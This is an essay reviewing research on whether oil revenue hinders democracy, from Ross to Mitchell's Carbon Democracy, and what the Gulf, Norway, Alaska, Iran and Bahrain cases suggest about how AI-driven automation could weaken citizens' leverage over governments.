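Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, collected the explanations that scholars had given for the lack of democracy in oil states. They come down to five:

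- Low taxes. A government with oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little may care less about how it spends the money.
- Spending that buys support, such as public jobs, subsidies and contracts.
- Control of groups. The government can pay for official unions and associations and leave little room for independent ones.
- Repression. It can afford more police, soldiers and equipment.
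- Fewer skilled jobs. Oil exports may create little work in industry and services, where people gain skills that help them organize and bargain.

Only the last explanation is about labor. The others are about money, and a state could get plenty of money from machines while most of its people still had jobs.

The tax explanation comes from the history of England and France, where rulers who wanted more revenue had to give taxpayers a say. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross cites, saw little sign of this pattern in the region, where heavy taxes had provoked rural revolts but no demands for democracy. Kuwait and Qatar fit the explanation better. Their rulers had relied on merchants for revenue, and Jill Crystal found that the rulers became less accountable to the merchants after the discovery of oil.

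Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. The analysis related each country's score to its fuel exports five years earlier, and accounted for income, religion and the country's previous score. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would score 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming employs far more people for the same export earnings, so this difference fits the idea that governments respond to people whose work they need. But it fits the explanations based on money just as well, because crop earnings go mostly to private growers rather than the state.

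Ross found some support for each explanation. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he accounted for the share of revenue a government raised through taxes on income, profits, goods and services, and by 6% when he accounted for military spending. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces than other countries but did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce. Ross called these results suggestive, because data were missing for many of the poorer and less democratic countries.

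### The dispute over oil and democracy

Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and any of these could explain why so few are democracies. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect under this method.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same objection with far more data in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They examined whether countries since 1800 had become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Of 53 countries that relied on such income, eight showed the expected pattern, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that resources do not cause autocracy.

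Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments took over the companies' fields or forced the companies to accept new contracts. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite put governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

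Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Suppose the average democracy score of oil states rises from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale, while that of other countries rises from 40 to 65. The oil states have become more democratic, but the gap between them and other countries has grown from 20 points to 35, which can't be seen from the oil states' scores alone.

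Their estimate of oil's effect depends on the year they assume the change took place. If it was 1980, a large increase in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it was 1984, the same increase lowers the score by 4.7 points. The political scientist Ranjit Lall estimated the data that many governments had failed to publish, and also found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalizations.

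Other researchers doubt that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no reliable long-run effect. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that the small monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula distort the statistics. Oil helped determine which of the region's territories became independent countries, so the data include monarchies that survived because of oil but leave out those that disappeared. After correcting for this, they find that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), they trace the supposed worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

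Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give the Gulf monarchies. Because they have never been democracies, they provide little evidence for a fixed-effects method, which looks only at changes within each country, but they strongly influence the results when countries are compared with each other. *The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, notes that half of the 166 countries in its study never changed from autocracy to democracy or back, and that its version of the fixed-effects method would have dropped all of them.

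Wiens and colleagues used a method that kept these countries in the analysis, and found that autocracies were less likely to become democracies the more they relied on oil and minerals. In one of their examples, Saudi Arabia starts with a 5% chance of being a democracy in ten years. If resource income rises permanently from 35% of its economy to 38.5%, the chance falls to 2.3%. In existing democracies, reliance on resources had no appreciable effect on whether democracy survived.

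Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, statistically combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy on average, though the relationship varied considerably by region and institutions. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, later made a narrower claim, that there is evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This narrower claim has the most support, and it gives people in autocracies more reason to worry about automation than it gives citizens of established democracies.

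### Taxes and windfalls within one country

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying people who live under the same laws. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe did this in *Lessons from Strange Cases* (2008), using 73 years of data on the US states. States that relied more on oil and other resources had slower economic growth and less competitive elections. In Louisiana in the 1930s, Governor Huey Long used oil taxes to pay for roads and schoolbooks, which helped him build a political machine that dominated the state. Oil did not end elections in any state, but the federal constitution and courts limited what a governor could do.

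Laura Paler tested the tax explanation in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), an experiment in Blora, an Indonesian district that expected more oil revenue. A public information campaign led some residents to think of the local budget as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and act against incumbent politicians. But when people learned how the government spent the money, the windfall group also became concerned about its misuse. People who pay no tax may still hold a government to account if they can see where its money goes.

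Low taxes can also fail to keep people quiet. Kubinec and Milner (2024), in *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, surveyed nearly 6,000 Algerians during the Hirak, a mass movement against the country's rulers. They told some respondents how low Algeria's sales taxes were and how heavily the government subsidized fuel, and these respondents then rated the government more highly. The information made wealthier respondents less willing to protest but poorer ones more willing. Fuel subsidies help car owners most, so poorer Algerians may have learned mainly that others were getting more than they were.

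### Living well without a say

A government that doesn't need its people could neglect them materially or deny them a say in how it rules. These often go together but don't have to. Omanis have little power over their government, but their lives have improved faster than those of almost anyone else. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) conflates the two when it falsely states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

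Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had rulers who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, the number of children per 1,000 who died young fell from 159 in 1971 to nine by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

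Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. When Sultan Qaboos took over Oman in 1970, left-wing rebels held much of Dhofar province, and he spent heavily on services to win people over. Omanis benefited from the threat of revolt even though the state did not need their work. A ruler whose machines could defeat any revolt would have less reason to be generous.

In the smaller Gulf states, the needed labor comes mostly from foreigners, who make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the towers and staff the hotels, but they cannot vote and risk deportation if they strike. Citizens receive free health care, subsidized housing and well-paid government jobs, many of which the state could do without. This suggests that governments can treat people well without needing their work. The foreigners' situation also shows that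 being needed does little to help workers whom an employer can send home and replace.

The citizens' comfort has not brought them much political power. The monarchies ban political parties and jail critics. Kuwait went furthest toward democracy, with an elected parliament that questioned ministers and blocked laws, but the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years. Qatar held its first elections for most seats on its legislative council in 2021 and abolished those elections three years later. Citizens can still gain materially when rulers are afraid. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and pay.

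Norway is the main example of a democracy that kept control of its oil. When companies found a large oil field in its waters in 1969, the country had been independent since 1905, and both men and women had been able to vote for more than half a century. Its elected governments taxed oil profits, now at a rate of 78%, and put much of the money into a public investment fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Voters have kept high taxes on their own incomes and spending, so the government still needs taxpayers, and most Norwegian adults still have jobs. Norway therefore shows that voters can take most of a rich industry's profits, but not that they could do so if nobody needed their work.

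Alaska comes closer to a state that pays its people instead of taxing them. It has had no personal income tax since 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. In 1976 its voters approved a Permanent Fund, which saves part of the oil revenue, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from it. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected spending the fund's earnings on government services.

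Voters had less control over the money than that vote suggested. Oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the yearly budget, like other spending, because the constitution protected the fund but not the payments. Voters then elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full amount. Dunleavy cut the state university's budget deeply in 2019 but could not get the legislature to keep paying dividends under the old formula. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, without adjusting for inflation.

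Alaskans could punish a governor who cut their dividend, but they could not make the state pay for both the dividend and everything else they wanted. They argued over how to divide public money, as voters in a democracy normally do. Saudis, by contrast, have never been able to vote on how much of the oil money goes to the royal family.

### Protest against rulers with oil money

Oil does not always prevent people from protesting. *Buying Quiescence* examined 153 autocracies between 1971 and 2016 and found no statistical link between income from oil or minerals and mass movements for democracy. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), by Jonathan Pinckney, found that a little oil and gas revenue made a nonviolent campaign more likely to begin, while a lot made it less likely. Both findings could be right, because an effect that rises and then falls can average out to zero, and a campaign to remove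 a ruler is not the same as a movement for democracy.

When people do protest, an oil-rich government may be better able to defeat them. Girod, Stewart and Walters argue in *Mass protests and the resource curse* (2018) that violence against protesters is more likely to draw larger crowds in countries without oil. A ruler with oil money can better withstand criticism at home and abroad, so people expect him to keep using force, and they eventually stay home. Their examples are Bahrain, where repression ended the uprising of 2011, and Egypt and Tunisia, where it backfired.

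Bahrain had about 570,000 citizens, and by common estimates more than 100,000 people joined the largest marches. Most were from the Shia majority, which had long complained of discrimination under a Sunni royal family. Trade unions called a general strike in March. Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the king, and police and soldiers cleared the protest camp at the Pearl Roundabout. Employers dismissed more than 4,000 people, many for taking part in the strike or the marches.

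The strikers had little chance of cutting off the king's income. Most of Bahrain's oil came from an offshore field shared with Saudi Arabia and run by the Saudi state company. The protesters were also unlikely to win over the security forces. The government kept most Shia out of the army and recruited Sunni policemen and soldiers from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan. These foreign recruits had few relatives in the crowd, and their right to stay in Bahrain depended on the king.

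Bahrain's own oil reserves are small, and its king also relied on a rich neighbor that did not want an uprising next door. A government with automated production could similarly ask an ally for machines or money if its own people stopped its supply.

### Oil workers and the fall of the shah

Iran's oil workers had the leverage that Bahrain's strikers lacked. In the autumn of 1978, as crowds demanded the removal of Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, about 37,000 oil workers stopped work. Output fell from around 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. At roughly $13 a barrel, that was a loss of nearly $60 million a day, or almost $1,600 per striker. The strikers were only about one in a thousand Iranians, but the government got most of its revenue from the oil they produced.

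The shah's government used troops and threats of dismissal to get many of the striking oil workers back to work in November. They struck again in December and stopped exports. Representatives of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the revolution, then arranged for them to pump enough oil for use at home but none for sale abroad. This hurt the government more than the public. The shah left the country in January 1979. In February the army declared itself neutral and his last government fell.

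The oil strike was one part of a much larger revolt. Bank employees, civil servants and shopkeepers stopped work too, and millions of people marched. The oil workers gained no lasting power from the revolution, because the new Islamic Republic suppressed their independent councils within a few years. But the strike shows that a state can be vulnerable to its people even when it needs very few of them.

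In December 2002, managers and many employees of Venezuela's state oil company also went on strike to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Production collapsed, and the economy shrank sharply. But the army stayed loyal, and Chávez used troops, retired workers and non-striking employees to restart production. He then dismissed about 18,000 people, close to half the company's staff. The difference from Iran suggests that cutting off a state's income works best when the ruler cannot count on his soldiers or find enough replacement workers before the money runs out.

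Iranians have not been able to repeat the oil strike of 1978 in more recent protests. When protests followed the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody in 2022, contract workers at several petrochemical plants walked out, but most permanent oil workers stayed on the job. The industry had come to rely heavily on contractors, whose employees are easier to dismiss. In late December 2025 shopkeepers in Tehran closed their stores over the collapse of the currency, and protests spread across the country. Security forces crushed them in January 2026. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more. The closed shops disrupted daily life, but no strike cut off the government's oil exports.

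### Coal, oil and the power to stop energy

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that the kind of energy a country used affected how much power its workers had. By the early twentieth century, industrial countries ran on coal, which huge numbers of workers dug, loaded and moved. Britain alone had more than a million miners. Miners worked underground, away from supervisors, and the coal left the mines along a few railways. Together, miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop most of a country's energy supply. Mitchell thinks this ability helped workers win the vote, pensions and other social insurance.

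Oil weakened that power. Producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers with oil than with coal, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines move oil with little labor, and a tanker can change course if workers strike at one port. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners' unions.

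The argument fits the earlier evidence on bottleneck tasks, but it claims too much if it treats energy as the only explanation for democracy. British miners lost the long strike of 1926, when the country still ran on coal, and won large raises in 1972 and 1974, after oil had replaced much of it. Strong unions and close communities also gave miners power that did not come from coal. Iran's oil workers did more damage to a government than most miners did. Mitchell himself describes Iraqi workers who stopped the flow of oil in 1948 by striking at a pumping station.

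Mitchell's account is more useful for examining a new industry, by asking how many people keep it running, how closely managers can watch them, and how easily its supply can be rerouted. On all three counts, AI services resemble oil more than coal. A company can move computing work between data centers within seconds, faster than a tanker can change course.

### How well the comparison with automated production holds

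Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" likens income from AI to income from oil. The two differ in several ways that affect what voters and protesters could do, and not all of these differences make the outlook worse.

In most oil states the government owns the oil, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthened autocrats only after they took control of the profits, so a government that did not own the AI systems would not automatically gain the same freedom. It would have to bargain with the companies for revenue, as early modern kings did with taxpayers. That would limit the government's power, but it would give the companies a say rather than the public.

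Private ownership could also make the rich more hostile to democracy. Latin America's oil states have been more democratic on average than their neighbors, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, oil lets elected governments pay for social programs without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. If the rich owned the machines, elected governments could pay for such programs only by taxing the rich. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such taxes give an elite more reason to resist democracy.

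Public ownership would remove this conflict. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock to start a public investment fund. Such a fund could give voters income that did not depend on their work, as in Norway and Alaska. It would also give the government money it did not have to ask taxpayers for. Where citizens could not remove their rulers, the same fund would make the country more like Saudi Arabia.

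AI income is also easier to move abroad than oil income, which weakens voters' position. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% because the oil lies under its waters. Irwin and colleagues point out that technology companies can transfer ownership of software to branches in low-tax countries. If a company earns $10 billion in profit in a country with a 78% tax rate, the government collects $7.8 billion if the company must report all of it there, but only $1.56 billion if it can report four-fifths elsewhere.

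Voters could respond by supporting taxes on something companies cannot move elsewhere. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on the sale of AI services, which a government could collect wherever customers used the services. If the same company had $30 billion in taxable sales in the country, a 10% sales tax would raise $3 billion wherever it reported its profits. However, they would exempt sales between businesses, so the tax would miss most of the economy if automated firms came to trade mostly with each other.

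The evidence is more encouraging for people who already live in democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, compared 12 countries that found oil with combinations of similar countries that had not. Most of the oil countries became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic beforehand did not. This agrees with Norway's experience and with Wiens and colleagues' finding that resource income does not bring down existing democracies.

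Being an established democracy may protect a country less against the effects of automation than against those of oil. Britain, Canada and Norway found oil when most of their people worked in other industries and paid taxes on their wages. Oil revenue added to those taxes, but machines that could do any job would shrink them. A yes-or-no measure of democracy can also miss a slow decline. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades when Chávez took office in 1999. He spent oil money on popular programs, which helped him keep winning elections while he weakened the courts and the press.

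Rulers with oil money still need soldiers. Ross found that it pays for larger military budgets but not larger armies, and Bahrain's king had to recruit soldiers and borrow others from neighboring states. Foreign soldiers may be less likely than locals to side with protesters, but they can go home if the pay stops or the danger grows. If machines could do the soldiers' work, rulers would no longer face this limit, so an automated state would be harder to resist in this respect than any oil state has been.

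Oil states also still need workers to maintain the wells, pumps and terminals. In Iran, striking oil workers helped bring down the government in 1978. AI production in 2026 depends on technicians, power workers and chip factories, which gives some people similar leverage for now, though many of them work in other countries. A strike at a chip factory in South Korea or Taiwan could hurt a government elsewhere, but that government's own citizens could not call it. If machines also did the maintenance, no group of workers could do what Iran's oil workers did.
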